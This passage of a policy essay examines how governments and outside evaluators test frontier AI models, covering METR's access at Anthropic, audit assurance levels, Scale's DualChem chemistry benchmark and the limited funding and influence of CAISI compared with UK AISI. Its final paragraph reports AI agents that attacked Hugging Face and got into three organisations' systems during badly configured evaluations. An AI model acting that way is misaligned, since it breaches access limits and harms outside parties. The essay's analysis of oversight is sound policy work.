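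In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that Anthropic also gave up its right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

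OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

The people who gain practice from these arrangements work for non-profits and private firms. A government would benefit from that practice only by sending its own staff, hiring the evaluators later or talking to them at length. There are also few such evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues expect some will have to drop other testing to do this work. Evaluators who share offices with a developer may also grow close to it. Financial supervisors have dealt with this problem for years, and some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they examined.

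### How much an audit takes on trust

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at how the company manages risk. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers treat AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally impossible for now.

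By this standard, METR's reviews of Anthropic's documents gave only limited assurance. A regulator that runs its own tests relies less on the company's claims about the model, but it still relies on the company to provide the right model and describe its training truthfully. Running tests doesn't move a regulator far up the scale unless it can also see how the company works.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the testing, partly so that society doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise. Policymakers would set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, much as a public board oversees the firms that audit American companies' accounts. The regulator would then judge auditors instead of models. That takes fewer people, but they would still have to tell a good audit from a bad one, and if the argument is right, they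 can't learn to do that from reading.

### A contractor that builds the tests

The US government has tried a cheaper approach, sharing the work with a company. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Scale AI, the centre's partner since February 2025, built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose the subject, experts collected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they had recognised them as risky.

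Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's dealings with governments, thinks that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He offered to build similar tests "over and over again across any domains that they care about". To decide whether a score of 67% is worrying, CAISI's staff would need to know how experts did, how strict the grading was and which questions Scale had discarded. Staff who had written some of the questions or regraded some of the answers could know this from experience, while others would have to ask Scale. Scale's lead researcher worked alongside CAISI, so CAISI's staff may have learned some of this.

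Scale also has its own interests. It sells testing, and Meta, whose models such tests measure, bought 49% of the company in 2025. A government that depends on Scale to explain the results is in a weaker position than one whose staff can regrade a sample themselves.

### CAISSI and UK AISI in 2026

CAISI has little money for that work. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published earlier that year, put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times the size. The American centre is far smaller even though most of the leading developers are American.

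The centre has also lost two leaders. The White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now fills in. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports on models. By November the centre had still published none, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

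The centre kept testing. In May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But testers who can't publish lose one of the main ways of learning that they were wrong, because outsiders can't compare the results with their own or point out a weak prompt.

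Testing did not give the centre much influence either. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the administration restricted exports of it, and that the findings appear to have made little difference to the decision. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the centre.

UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems better connected. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The difference could come from greater skill, more staff or just a better arrangement for reporting findings, since developers choose what to include in their cards.

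In both countries, then, the people who run the tests don't make the decisions. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing plays if companies also hire outside evaluators. One answer is that officials need someone on their own side who can tell them whether to believe those evaluators, though this helps only if the officials ask.

### A small testing team and its risks

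A few hands-on testers could serve a whole agency. Most reviewers would read reports, question developers and regrade samples of transcripts, while the testers reran variations of the few tests whose results looked doubtful or mattered most. The reviewers would pick up some of the testers' judgment by working beside them, which is how Collins and Evans think people learn a craft's language without practising it. The NRC comes close to this, since its research staff run codes and support the reviewers who decide on licences.

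Even a small team is hard to staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress in July that people with the skills for testing can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted experts to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would double CAISI's budget to $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the agency needed closer to $100 million. Short tours bring in people with recent experience, which is useful in a field that changes within months. But the agency also keeps losing the people who know its past mistakes, and some testers will soon want a job at a company they are judging.

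Testers can also grow attached to their own methods. The NRC concentrated on large pipe breaks partly because those were the accidents it had learned to calculate. An institute that has spent two years on a scaffold will be slow to find fault with it, and its staff may distrust any developer whose results differ from theirs. Exchanging tests with other institutes, as members of the international network have begun to do, can help them find out who is wrong, and so can hiring people who learned the work elsewhere.

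Testing can itself cause accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations through badly configured tests, and Charnock and colleagues cite a report of a similar accident at Meta. A government team that tests hacking skills runs the same risk, and an accident would be more embarrassing for its agency, which may have to investigate such accidents at companies. Staff who only need practice can avoid most of the danger by varying harmless tests on freely available models, and leave hazardous tests to a few people with the equipment to contain them.
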